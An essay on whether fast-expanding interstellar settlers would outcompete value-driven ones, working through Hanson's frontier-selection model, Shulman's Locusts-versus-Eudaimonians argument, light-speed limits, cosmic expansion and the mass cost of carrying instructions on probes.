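# How the speed of light limits the advantage of fast-expanding settlers over value-driven ones

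## How far settlers can reach in an expanding universe

Research on the long-term settlement of space draws on economics, engineering and cosmology. Much of it concerns civilisations able to send craft to other stars and eventually to other galaxies. Some settlers might care only about expanding, and spend whatever they find on expanding faster. One question is how much others would lose if they also cared about what they build in the places they reach, and held something back for it.

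The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that the fastest travelers would win the competition for the frontier, the moving outer edge of the settled region. If so, value-driven settlers could lose nearly everything to faster rivals. Two facts of physics limit this loss. Nothing travels faster than light, so a settler already close to light speed can be only slightly slower than any rival, however many resources the rival devotes to speed. The expansion of the universe is also accelerating, which leaves only a finite number of galaxies within reach, so a tiny difference in speed cannot grow into an unlimited lead.

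### Probes and the cost of speed

The settlers in this literature are mostly probes, uncrewed craft that build copies of themselves from local material when they arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated what this would take in *Eternity in six hours*. Their probe lands on an asteroid, spreads solar collectors, extracts metals and other materials from the rock, and builds the industry it needs to launch more probes. They put the mass of the self-copying part at 30 grams, partly by analogy with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Their upper bound was 500 tonnes, from a deliberately conservative 1980 design that would need 500 years to copy itself. The two masses differ by a factor of more than ten million, which shows how speculative the engineering is.

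Launching a probe of mass m at speed v takes a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ (gamma) is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) uses this formula to calculate launch energies. At everyday speeds, γ is very close to 1 and the energy grows with the square of the speed. As v approaches c, the energy grows without limit.

| Speed | Gamma | Launch energy, in multiples of mc² |
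|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 80% of c | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 99% of c | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| 99.9% of c | 22.4 | 21.4 |

Converting a probe's entire mass into energy would release mc². Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed multiplies the launch energy by three and a half but increases the speed by less than one percent. So a settler travelling at 99% of light speed will never meet a rival more than about 1% faster, and the rival needs more and more energy for each further gain in speed.

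### The reachable universe

When a probe travels to a distant galaxy, its destination recedes during the trip because the space between them expands. Planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies do not grow, because gravity holds them together. Cosmologists track the expansion with the scale factor, a(t), which is 1 today and was smaller in the past. Based on current measurements, it will reach 2 in about 11 billion years, when all large distances will be twice what they are today.

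Comoving distance removes the effect of the universe's expansion. It is the distance at a given moment divided by the scale factor at that moment, with the scale factor set to 1 today. A galaxy 10 billion light-years away today will be 20 billion light-years away when the scale factor reaches 2, but its comoving distance will still be 10 billion light-years. Comoving volume is the natural measure of territory because, on large scales, equal comoving volumes hold roughly equal numbers of galaxies.

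Light slows down on this grid as the universe expands. In a short time dt, a flash of light crosses c·dt of actual space, but each unit of the grid has by then grown by the factor a, so the flash covers only c·dt/a of comoving distance. Adding up these steps from now into the infinite future gives the integral ∫ c dt/a(t), which is the farthest comoving distance that anything leaving today can reach. Whether this distance is finite depends on how fast a(t) grows. In ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model, a constant dark energy comes to dominate the expansion, and lengths eventually double every 12 billion years, according to Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021).

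If the universe already expanded at that steady pace, light would cover about 8.7 billion light-years of the grid in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, half of that in the next, and so on. These distances add up to 17.3 billion light-years, the farthest the light could ever reach. The true limit is slightly lower, 16.5 billion light-years by Ord's integration, because matter still makes the universe expand faster today than dark energy alone would.

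The reachable universe is everything inside that radius, meaning everything that a signal sent now at light speed could ever reach. Ord calls it the affectable universe, and cosmologists call its boundary the event horizon. The radius changes slightly depending on which measured constants are used. In *Studying the Behavior of Radial Free Geodesics in ΛCDM Model*, Nemoul, Guergouri and Mimouni (2024) used the 2018 results of the Planck satellite to calculate that light can have travelled 47 billion comoving light-years since the Big Bang and could travel 63.68 billion in total by the end of time. The difference, 16.7 billion light-years, is how far light leaving now could travel. Sandberg's horizon of 4.71 billion parsecs, or 15.4 billion light-years, fits the older constants that he and Armstrong had used in 2013. Only dark energy that varies over time would change the radius by more.

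Ord estimates that the reachable universe holds about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe. Its boundary moves inward by about one light-year a year in comoving coordinates, putting about three more galaxies permanently out of reach each year. Light would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% of them within 100 billion, while stars are still burning. In about 150 billion years, expansion will have isolated the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and about 54 other galaxies that gravity binds to it.

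The limit on how far settlers can reach lies beyond the distance at which galaxies start to recede faster than light, about 14.4 billion light-years. Ord explains that a light ray that has already crossed part of the distance is itself receding from its starting point faster than c, because the space behind it keeps expanding, so it can catch some galaxies that also recede faster than c. Similarly, Davis notes in the thesis *Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons* that astronomers routinely see galaxies that have always receded faster than light.

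### Why a coasting probe slows down

Light passes every galaxy at the same speed. A coasting probe, which gets one launch and no further push, does not, and the reason has to do with which galaxy one measures against. *Thermodynamics of Cosmic Defect Network Evolution* (2015) derives the effect in a few lines. Let the probe pass galaxy A at speed v, in units where light's speed is 1. A short time dt later it has moved a distance v·dt and is passing galaxy B. But B recedes from A at speed H·v·dt, where H is the expansion rate, so the probe passes B a little more slowly than it passed A. Subtracting the velocities by the rule of special relativity gives a loss of

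Hv(1 − v²) dt.

The probe keeps losing speed relative to nearby galaxies as it travels from one to the next. No drag acts on it, and Davis's thesis identifies the belief in such a drag as a common error. *Can an Infinitely Long Object Fit in an Expanding Universe?* (2020) calls the loss "just a bookkeeping exercise", a result of splitting the probe's velocity into a part due to expansion and a part relative to nearby galaxies. The loss still matters to settlers, because speed relative to nearby galaxies determines how soon the probe reaches the next one.

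The factor (1 − v²) protects fast probes. It equals 1/γ², which is about 0.02 at 99% of light speed, so such a probe at first sheds speed some fifty times more slowly, in proportion, than a slow one does. Adding up the losses leads to an exact law, which Nemoul and colleagues reach by another route, from a quantity that stays constant in free motion: the probe's momentum relative to the galaxies around it, γmv, falls as 1/a. With a launch speed of v₀ today, the speed at any later time is

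v = v₀ / √(a²(1 − v₀²) + v₀²).

Putting numbers into the formula gives the middle columns below. The last column applies the simpler rule that speed itself falls as 1/a.

| Launch speed | Speed when a = 2 (in 11 billion years) | Speed when a = 10 (in 39 billion years) | Speed when a = 2, if speed fell as 1/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 27.7% | 5.8% | 25% |
| 80% of c | 55.5% | 13.2% | 40% |
| 99% of c | 96.2% | 57.4% | 49.5% |
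| 99.9% of c | 99.6% | 91.3% | 50% |

Sandberg states the simpler rule, that a coasting craft's speed falls as 1/a. This is accurate for slow craft, whose gamma stays near 1 so that momentum and speed fall together, but badly wrong for the fast craft that most of the argument is about. His formula for the maximum reach in an exponentially expanding universe, v₀/H, has a related error because it assumes the craft keeps its speed relative to each galaxy it passes. Even at that constant speed, the craft's progress across the comoving grid slows by a factor of 1/a as the grid stretches. A slow coasting probe also loses momentum, which adds a second factor of 1/a and halves its reach to v₀/2H. The numerical distances in the same paper are not affected, since they come from a full integration by Stuart Armstrong and agree with the exact law.

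A settler can also avoid coasting by breaking the journey into shorter trips and relaunching at full speed from each stop, as Ord suggests. Galaxies lie millions of light-years apart, so the flights would probably take far longer than the stops, and the average speed would stay close to the top speed. A settler who relaunches this way and averages a fraction F of light speed reaches F times as far as light does. The gain over coasting is large at moderate speeds, nearly doubling the reach at half the speed of light, but small very close to c. However, a coasting probe arrives more slowly, so it needs less fuel to brake.

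### Alone, against neighbours, and against strangers

What a slower settler loses depends on which other settlers exist. A settler's speed shortfall, δ, is the fraction by which its average speed falls below another's. For a restarting settler whose average speed is 1% below the fastest anyone can achieve, δ is 0.01.

If a settler is alone, the radius it can reach shrinks in proportion to its speed, and the volume with the cube of the radius, so a settler that travels 1% slower reaches about 3% fewer galaxies. Those galaxies stay unsettled, because the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach before the settler can get there.

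A settler that travels 1% slower than a rival from the same starting point can lose almost everything to it. Leaving expansion aside, a probe at 99% of light speed takes about 100 million years longer to travel 10 billion light-years than one moving at very nearly c. If whoever arrives first keeps the galaxy, and the faster settler has sent a probe to every galaxy, the slower one finds each of its destinations occupied. Sandberg assumes that the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, because a defender able to turn matter into energy could burn up a site's resources rather than surrender them. The invader would then have spent resources on the trip and gained nothing. The result holds only if the two settlers leave at about the same time, the faster one wants every target, and the first to arrive does keep the galaxy.

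When rivals start in distant galaxies, each is closer to its own surroundings than the other is. Two equally fast civilisations that set out at the same moment meet halfway. If one is 1% slower, the meeting point moves towards it by a quarter of one percent of the distance between them. For civilisations 10 billion light-years apart, that is 25 million light-years, which a head start of some 50 million years would cancel. Timing can therefore matter more than speed, and sometimes determines whether more speed helps. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considered a civilisation that sets out when it can already see another one expanding. A higher practical speed limit helps the latecomer only up to a point, beyond which it helps the earlier civilisation more.

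Distance also determines whether settlers face competition. According to Ord, a civilisation at our point in cosmic history must now be within about 33 billion light-years of Earth, twice the radius of the reachable universe, to affect anything humanity can reach. Civilisations that set out earlier could come from farther away. If no civilisation of either kind is in range and there are no rivals at home, a settler who travels 1% slower loses only 3% of the galaxies it could have reached.

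## 1998–2008: Hanson's argument that the frontier goes to the fastest

Hanson's argument began with a puzzle in astronomy. If other civilisations can travel between stars, some have had billions of years to reach Earth, yet nobody has found a trace of one. Astronomers who wrote about this often guessed at the character of advanced societies. Michael Papagiannis, for instance, argued in 1984 that only civilisations that gave up material growth would last, so highly ethical and spiritual ones would fill the galaxy. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) set out to replace such guesses with economic theory. Like Papagiannis, he relied on natural selection, but he applied it to the frontier, where it favours speed over every other trait.

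The idea came from Carl Feynman's remark that selection might eventually determine how frontier colonists behave. If it does, one can predict their behaviour without knowing what they originally wanted.

### From one landing to the next

Hanson calls the probes seeds and the places they settle oases. An oasis could be a star or anything else that concentrates useful resources in nearly empty space. A seed lands at an oasis and founds a colony, which later launches new seeds towards oases farther out. Many of these new seeds break down or hit dust on the way, and the survivors repeat the cycle.

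The first seed to land on an oasis keeps it. Colonists decide how long to stay before launching seeds, how far and how fast the seeds fly, and how many resources to put into hardness, meaning a seed's ability to survive the flight. If lineages make these choices differently and colonies mostly take after their ancestors, a lineage that advances at 10% of light speed, stops included, will fall steadily behind one that advances at 11% and find more and more of the oases ahead of it occupied. After enough generations, only the lineages with the highest sustainable average speed will remain at the frontier.

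To work out what these lineages do, Hanson writes down how many seeds one colony delivers to the next generation:

G = R / (C × A)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Distance a seed flies from one oasis to the next |
| v, h | Speed and hardness of the seed |
| s | Time a colony grows before it launches, including the time a seed needs to stop |
| T | Time from one landing to the next, equal to s + x/v |
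| R | Resources the colony has after time s, minus the fixed cost of a launch site |
| C | Cost of each seed, which depends on v and h |
| A | Number of seeds a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive the flight |
| G | Number of surviving seeds per colony |

At a stable leading edge, colonists choose x, T, v and h so as to

maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

The ratio x/T is the average speed of advance. The constraint is there because a lineage that delivers fewer than one seed per colony dies out.

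An example with invented numbers shows why G ends up at exactly 1. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so G is 2 and the lineage doubles every generation. The colony grows for 80 years before launching, and each seed then travels 10 light-years in 20 years, at half the speed of light, so the lineage advances at an average of 10% of light speed. If the colony's resources grow by 5% a year, a rival that launches about 14 years earlier can launch only 500 seeds. One of them survives, so the rival's lineage still replaces itself, and it advances at 11.6% of light speed. Any lineage with G above 1 could give up some growth for speed in this way, and sooner or later some branch of it will. This can continue until, on average, only one seed from each oasis survives, which makes G equal to 1. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson's 2008 book chapter, compares this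 to plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds and leave one successor each. A colony might launch ten seeds or ten trillion. Hanson adds that on a spherical frontier, which has a growing area to fill, colonists would slow down somewhat so that more seeds survive.

Hanson's equations also show what sets the top speed. In simplified notation, the best average speed w satisfies

1/w = 1/v + m/g,

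where m is the share of seeds lost per light-year near the end of the flight and g is the yearly growth rate of the colony's resources at launch. Each side is a number of years per light-year. A seed flying at half the speed of light needs two years for each light-year. If 5% of seeds die per light-year and colonies grow by 10% a year, the lineage spends another half a year per light-year growing replacements. It therefore advances at 40% of light speed. Faster growth and tougher seeds raise the average speed just as surely as a better engine does.

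Tougher seeds have a large advantage. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it has the same effect on survival as halving the distance. Suppose one seed in a trillion survives a trip. One in a million would then survive half the trip, so a million seeds with half the risk per light-year do as well as a trillion ordinary ones. Halving the risk again reduces the number needed to a thousand. A colony could therefore use up to a million times more resources per seed to achieve the first halving without being worse off. Hanson admits that a perfectly constant risk causes a problem elsewhere in his model. Behind the frontier, where many oases are occupied, every seed would do better to fly on to emptier space than to land, so none would ever land. This doesn't affect the comparison of seed numbers, which concerns the very edge, where every oasis is still free.

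Under the same constant risk, the fastest colonists wait to launch until their colony's growth has begun to slow. While growth is still accelerating, the extra seeds they gain from a short delay more than make up for the lost time. Hanson applies this to Earth and suggests that anyone trying to win the frontier would stay in the solar system until economic growth, which has sped up over history, starts to slow.

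### Behind the frontier

Most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the edge, so the behaviour of colonists who fall back matters more than that of the leaders. Colonists fall back mostly through bad luck, because they launched late or flew slowly. Hanson assumes that they keep their ancestors' preferences and still want descendants near the edge. More of the oases within their range are occupied, so they stay longer, try poorer types of oasis and put more resources into finding out which ones are free. With seeds of a given hardness, each generation launches more seeds at lower speeds than the last, and on average lands farther behind.

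An oasis where growth is too slow is useless to colonists trying to catch up, so they pass it by. Colonists who remain at an oasis after its main launch also want to leave as soon as possible, at least if the launch has lowered the growth rate there. Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks standing. The "commons" of his title is space that nobody owns, and burning it means using it up in the race to claim more.

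When asked on a mailing list what exactly colonists would burn, Hanson answered in March 1999 that they would burn whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a site that can launch more seeds. If comets served this purpose better than asteroids, a wave of colonists would leave behind systems with many asteroids and few comets. The remaining resources may still be usable, but they do not help anyone get ahead of the frontier, and colonists who stay to use them fall behind it.

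This gave Hanson an answer to the astronomers' puzzle. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. Building something to collect the rest might take too long for colonists in a hurry, so a wave of them could have passed Earth long ago without touching the Sun. He listed signs to look for: a distant wall of frontier activity, a suspicious shortage of fast-growth resources nearby, abandoned mines, and the debris of failed seeds. Any of these would be hard to distinguish from the natural features of a region that nobody had ever visited.

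The empty region behind the frontier is the weakest part of the 1998 argument, as Hanson recognized, because slower settlers with other preferences could follow the first wave and live on what it left. He calculated that a second wave from the same origin would reach half the volume of the first if it moved at 79% of its speed, since 0.79 cubed is about one half. Settlers who care about more than speed could therefore still gain a lot of territory, but only if the fast settlers did not hold on to what they passed. In March 1998 a correspondent proposed that mutations would produce "squatters" who stay put, and that others would follow the pioneers anyway. Hanson called this plausible and said he had not modelled it.

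### Could anyone stop the race?

Within days of the paper's release, the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that colonists would have no reason to hurry if they could agree on who gets which oasis before anyone arrives. Hanson replied in March 1998 that property rights could only slow the wave down, because without them it already moves as fast as it can. A slower wave would let "sooners" slip ahead, a name borrowed from settlers who sneaked into Oklahoma before the land there was legally open. The effort needed to catch sooners grows roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai had suggested that others could stigmatise and attack the descendants of violators wherever they met, but this threat would not deter sooners who stay ahead of the law-abiding.

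Dai (1998) then raised a harder objection. If colonists of common ancestry who respect one another's claims hold a wide stretch of the frontier, the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders with other lineages, and the interior might remain relatively untouched. Hanson doubted this would last, but said someone would have to build a model to find out, which neither of them did in the exchange. A neighbour would need longer to cut across in front of a wider stretch, so a few large, peaceful lineages might burn much less than many small ones.

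The programmer Hal Finney asked in 2000 whether the first colonisers could "lock in" principles in their daughter colonies, since engineered probes need not evolve the way animals do. Hanson replied that this depends on the ability to coordinate and commit, not on intelligence, foresight or compassion. Firms would all gain from an agreement to keep prices high, but such agreements usually fail, even among clever and wealthy firms, because each firm also gains by secretly undercutting the agreed price. A single colonising agency could take its time, but to keep others from rushing ahead it would need to project force farther and faster than reproducing colonists can move, which Hanson found hard to imagine.

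I think the cartel comparison is weaker than he suggests, because firms cannot rewrite their competitors' motives, whereas Finney's colonisers design the motives of theirs. If they make probes that copy their values faithfully, there may be no sooners to catch. But they would have to succeed everywhere, and so would every other group able to launch.

Hanson made the condition more precise in his 2008 chapter, arguing that coordination matters most when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is growing and innovating quickly, richer and more advanced ships can overtake anybody who leaves without permission. Once growth slows and technology stops improving, a head start becomes very hard to close. If a strong government kept every colonist to one standard personality for a million years, that personality would set the pace of expansion, however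 slow. But if a varied enough group gets away fast enough, it is too late to coordinate.

### Colonists who stay behind

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* appeared in *Year Million*, a collection of essays on the very distant future. It retells the 1998 model without equations. "Hardscrapple" describes life at the frontier, where colonists spend almost nothing on luxuries. Hanson thinks they could still find value, nobility and happiness in such lives. He also notes that a lineage might decide winning requires giving up too much, and be content to lose.

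He also revised, or at least completed, the first paper's account of the regions the wave leaves behind. If a colony doesn't spend everything on its seeds, a few colonists might stay, give up on the frontier, and develop the oasis at leisure. Even if this happens at only a few oases, those colonists can later send seeds to the deserted ones nearby and soon fill the whole area. Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes far more resources than it yields, so whoever settles first can hold out indefinitely.

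Each type of colonist's final share of a region depends on how common its ancestors were on the leading edge when the wave passed, and on the fraction of oases where those ancestors left permanent settlers. A slow lineage loses out because it was never at the front. A lineage that kept up with the front while leaving a few settlers along the way does very well, and those settlers can pursue whatever they like.

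Selection at the edge works against leaving anybody behind, but only weakly, according to Hanson. If the invented colony from before holds back a thousandth of its resources and grows by 5% a year, it must wait about one extra week to send out the same number of seeds. A rival that holds back nothing gains that week at every stop. Over 10,000 flights of 10 light-years each, roughly the width of the Milky Way, the weeks add up to 200 years, and the more generous lineage ends up some 23 light-years behind on a trip of 100,000. Whether even this lag is too much depends on how many rivals are competing. Hanson concludes that the behaviour of those who stay could be "somewhat arbitrary", since selection affects it so little.

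### How much the model proves

The core of the argument is true almost by definition, because settlers who move more slowly than the front soon fall behind it. If values affect speed and pass from one colony to the next, the front will end up with the values that go with the highest sustainable speed. Hanson pointed out in 1999 that every competitive environment has its own best rate of trading the present against the future, and that those who are too greedy fall behind, as do those who are too restrained. Selection therefore does not reward wastefulness as such.

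Hanson's equations cover only part of his argument. They assume that all colonists already share the same preferences and the same unchanging technology. He solves for what colonists do once selection has finished, but doesn't calculate how long selection takes. In the later chapter, he says selection would need personalities that stay stable from one generation to the next, enough variety among them, and enough generations, but he doesn't say how much is enough. He thinks a few colonists who put winning above everything else would suffice if the race lasts long enough. He made a modest estimate, a chance of 5% or more that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years, though others often treat his argument as a forecast. The 1998 paper was under revision for the planetary science journal *Icarus* in 1999, but in 2022 Hanson's publication list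 still had it as neither peer reviewed nor edited.

The number of generations depends on the length of the flights. As Sandberg notes, settlement distances in Hanson's model are small, so there are a great many generations. The 2008 chapter explicitly assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage, and that the fastest way to go far is to stop often. Hanson was less sure of this in *The Great Filter*, another 1998 essay, where he pictured colonists sending faster and riskier probes on ever longer journeys, with no obvious limit to their speed except that of light. If probes can fly straight to other galaxies, the settlers who arrive are only a few generations removed from those who launched them. Selection then has little time to change what they value, and the outcome depends mainly on who could launch at the start and what they wanted.

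Hanson also assumes unlimited time and room for the race. He neglects the evolution of the universe, so his front can keep advancing through evenly spread oases until even the smallest difference in speed has separated the faster lineages from the slower ones. His condition picks out the fastest strategy but doesn't compare it with the runner-up, so it doesn't show how small that difference might be. His formula for the average speed does include the light-speed limit, because the term 1/v can never fall below one year per light-year, whatever resources a lineage uses. If two lineages both advance at close to light speed and differ by 1%, the faster one needs about a hundred flights to gain the length of a single flight on the other.

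## 2012: Shulman's argument that values barely slow a probe

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman compared the fastest possible settlers with others who care about more than speed, a comparison that Hanson's equations leave out. He imagined two advanced civilisations that live near each other in an otherwise empty universe and start expanding at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they produce little welfare, or even misery. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives.

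If the Locusts always capture nearly everything, nobody can do much about the waste. If the two sides split the reachable universe evenly and waste nothing, the result is half as good, by Eudaimonian standards, as having it all. Shulman expected something close to the even split, for five reasons:

1. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly maximum speed first and produce welfare later.
2. The instruction to do so adds almost nothing to a probe's mass or travel time.
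3. The reachable universe is finite, so a tiny difference in speed cannot grow for ever.
4. Digital copying preserves instructions far better than biological reproduction preserves genes.
5. Burning resources for speed pays less and less as unclaimed space runs out.

### Expand first, live well later

Selection at the frontier depends on what settlers do, whatever their motives. Settlers who ultimately want as many good lives as possible have much the same reason to hurry as Locusts, because they can later fill every galaxy they reach first. One reader objected that resources spent on happiness can't go into new probes, so the Locusts would launch more of them. Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians would also build probes first, then switch to welfare as doing so slowed their expansion less.

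Hanson agreed that a group with a large share of the initial frontier can end up with a large share of the unburned resources, provided it first competes as aggressively as everyone else. It must also leave an oasis unused until the frontier has moved too far ahead for the oasis to affect the race, which he said takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". A commenter pointed out that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

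Hanson replied that the Eudaimonians could end up with less than an even split. If they make up 1% of the settlers who set out, waiting will leave them with about 1% of the remaining resources, and the Locusts may burn a good deal before then. He also referred Shulman to his own 2008 chapter, in which the values of the colonists who stay behind depend on who happened to stay. Shulman's settlers instead plan the switch before they leave, so the founders decide what eventually fills the settled regions.

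The wait may also be shorter than Shulman suggests. He has the Eudaimonians hold back until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, which would take billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg have their probes fly straight to their targets, and calculate that they could settle every reachable star in two or three stages. After a star has powered its last launch, it can do little more to help the race than send advice. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a message sent a century after a probe that travels at 99% of light speed would catch up with it about 9,900 years later. That would be in time to improve the launchers the probe will build on arrival, and sending the message would take only a small part of the star's output.

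### The weight of an instruction

A probe that settles distant galaxies needs guidance software, astronomical maps and a technical library. Shulman guessed that these might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and that directives about welfare would add perhaps one part in a billion. Because engines, shielding and tools would weigh far more than the data, he put the loss of speed at about a trillionth. In the time the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years, and they would cover the remaining 0.01 in less than four days. He argued that meteorite impacts, radiation from supernovae and the uneven spacing of stars would make a much larger difference.

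Armstrong and Sandberg give storage densities that allow a check on the estimate. The most compact memory they consider reasonably imaginable is a diamond made of carbon-12 and carbon-13 atoms, which serve as the zeros and ones. It would hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. A billionth of an exabyte is one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and would weigh 0.16 trillionths of a gram in this form. DNA holds 9.13 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, so the same directives would weigh about 55 times as much, still less than a trillionth of the weight of a 30-gram replicator. Experimenters had already stored 5.27 megabits in DNA at about two thirds of that density.

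Extra mass costs a fast probe surprisingly little speed. If the launch energy stays the same, (γ − 1)m must stay the same too, so increasing the mass by a small fraction μ reduces the speed by a fraction

μ / (γ(γ + 1)).

At 99% of light speed, γ is 7.1 and the denominator is about 57, so 1% more mass reduces the speed by less than 0.02%. Adding a gigabyte of data stored in diamond to a 30-gram replicator would delay its arrival by about half a minute over 10 billion light-years. On these assumptions, Shulman's figure of one trillionth overstates the penalty by a factor of about ten thousand.

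Settlers could also keep the same speed and collect energy for longer. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the Sun could power probes at 99% of light speed to every galaxy within their range in 8,310 seconds, even if the settlers capture only a third of its output and lose half of that in the launch. These probes carry antimatter rockets for braking. The fuel needed is proportional to the mass that lands, so making the replicator 1% heavier makes the collection time 1% longer. The table compares both options, again over 10 billion light-years and ignoring cosmic expansion.

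| Cargo added to a 30-gram replicator | Added mass | Delay with the same launch energy | Delay at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gigabyte of directives | 0.16 trillionths of a gram | 30 seconds | Under a nanosecond |
| One stored human mind | 16 billionths of a gram | 34 days | 4 millionths of a second |
| A million stored minds | 16 milligrams | 93,000 years | 4 seconds |
| A crewed ship | 1,000 tonnes | Never arrives | 8,800 years |

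The figures for minds use Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate that a brain's connections would fill 100 terabytes. At that size, a gram of diamond could hold roughly all the world's data in 2013 plus the minds of everyone in Britain. Settlers with energy to spare should be able to bring people along as data by using more of it, with little loss of speed.

Shulman's estimate assumes that someone can write the directives. A reader asked why it should be easy to program a machine to maximise welfare. Shulman replied that choosing what to program is a separate problem, and that a civilisation able to build such probes should be able to encode whatever it chose. Another critic noted that rich and interesting lives are probably harder to specify than simple pleasure. A longer specification would barely slow a probe, since even a thousand gigabytes would weigh almost nothing. But working out what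 to write could take a long time, and a rival may launch in the meantime.

### Four days in a finite universe

To show what would happen if unclaimed resources never ran out, Shulman places the two home worlds ten light-years apart and makes the Eudaimonians a trillionth slower. After a trillion trillion light-years of travel, the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead and could have enclosed them. But cosmic expansion prevents either group from travelling that far. Even to fall behind by the ten light-years between the home worlds, the Eudaimonians would have to travel ten trillion light-years, about 600 times the radius of the reachable universe.

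Shulman thought that even without a limit, the slower side might keep much of a sphere billions of light-years across, but he could have given a larger figure. If both sides send probes everywhere and whoever arrives first keeps the place, the slower side gets a sphere with a diameter of about d/δ, where d is the distance between the homes and δ is the speed shortfall. For homes ten light-years apart and a shortfall of one trillionth, the diameter is ten trillion light-years. The reachable universe is so small compared with this sphere that the border through it is almost flat, with half the galaxies on each side. A shortfall of 1% would leave the Eudaimonians a sphere only 1,000 light-years across, a small part of the Milky Way.

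A late start can do as much damage. If both sides travel at very nearly light speed and the Eudaimonians leave τ years after the Locusts, they reach a fraction

(1 − τ/d)/2

of the distant galaxies first, with d in light-years. Arriving 0.01 years late, as in Shulman's estimate, reduces their share from 50% to 49.95%. A delay of five years reduces it to 25%, and after ten years they have lost practically everything. This assumes that probes arrive exactly on schedule. Random delays much longer than ten years would soften the result and give the latecomer a larger share. For two groups that start from the same place, everything depends on such randomness, which Sandberg's share formula of 2018 takes into account.

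### When burning stops paying

In Shulman's extreme examples, Locusts behind the frontier might take whole solar systems apart to build many-stage rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of catching up. Or they might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send advice that briefly makes the leaders a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would do such things only while they expected to gain more resources for good lives than they used up.

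For settlers without rivals, travelling a trillionth faster would gain only three trillionths of 20 billion galaxies, or 0.06 of a galaxy. With a rival ten light-years away, the same increase would bring them to the distant galaxies 0.01 years earlier. If probes kept exactly to schedule, that would win them another 0.05% of those galaxies, or about ten million. This is a negligible share, but the Eudaimonians would gladly burn a cluster to gain that many galaxies.

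Settlers would rarely get the chance to trade resources for speed. They can't dismantle a cluster before reaching it, and if probes fly straight to their targets, most of the other probes are already on their way by then. In the race of short hops that Hanson described in 1998, settlers can make that trade at every stop. Even then, the motive weakens as places are occupied, because fewer remain for a faster probe to win. Shulman points out that Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last places they settle, and could cut back well before that. Locusts might go on burning, but by then they would mostly be using up their own resources.

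### Instructions that last for billions of years

One critic doubted that the directives would survive. If a copying error produced a lineage that ignored welfare and expanded slightly faster, that lineage would take over the frontier. Shulman answered that computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes meaningful mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

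In a later discussion of *AGI and lock-in*, a study of whether advanced AI could make institutions and values last almost indefinitely, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to preserve a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. The reply assumed the error rate of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, at which a single unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of staying correct for that long. The solution is to store several copies of every bit and reset them all once a day to the majority value. With three copies, a petabyte would still pick up about a million errors, but with five it would have a 99.99% chance of surviving without any. Keeping five such sets in different places, in case of accidents, brings the total to 25 times the original storage. Protecting everything this way could put a civilisation at a competitive disadvantage, but protecting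 a few crucial files would add very little mass, about four trillionths of a gram for a gigabyte of directives.

This scheme needs someone to supply power and replace worn-out hardware. A probe has to last billions of years without that help, and error correction won't work if the whole memory decays. The probe also can't count on checking its data against copies on other probes. For travel at 99% of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending 40 probes to each galaxy because they expect dust to destroy nearly all of them.

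An AI's values could also change even if it is copied perfectly. If it keeps its goals in a separate file, preserving the file preserves the goals. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's values are like that, new experiences could change them. Direct flights reduce this risk because, in the most extreme version of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, at most two steps separate the founders from any of their descendants.

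### Values that cost more than data

Shulman's conclusion is strongest for values that a probe can carry as instructions and act on later. Some values, however, require mass, time or territory while the race is still going on. *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, treats inherent competitive disadvantages of good values as the hardest version of the problem.

Carrying living passengers is the clearest example of a value that could slow settlers down. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a ship with human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tons, and even a 1,000-tonne ship would take 8,800 years' worth of collected sunlight to launch in the numbers needed. That is far too long to compete with a rival ten light-years away. But passengers would cause this delay only if settlers insisted on travelling in person in the first wave, because small probes could claim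 the galaxies and crewed ships could follow. Hanson had already suggested in 2008 that colonists might arrive as signals after a seed had built something to receive them.

If the founders spend more than four days thinking before launch, they lose more than the whole estimated loss from the payload. Shulman's proposal would let them postpone much of that thinking, because the directives could tell a probe to obey later orders. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a message sent 100 million years after a probe travelling at 99% of light speed would reach a galaxy 10 billion light-years away at about the same time as the probe. The founders could launch at once and spend those 100 million years deciding what to do with the galaxies. This also partly answers a reader who found it bizarre to dictate values to beings billions of years in the future, since our descendants will know better what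 they want. However, anyone who seized the transmitter or learned to forge its messages would gain control of everything the probes had claimed. Any doubts about whether to launch at all would also still have to be settled before launch.

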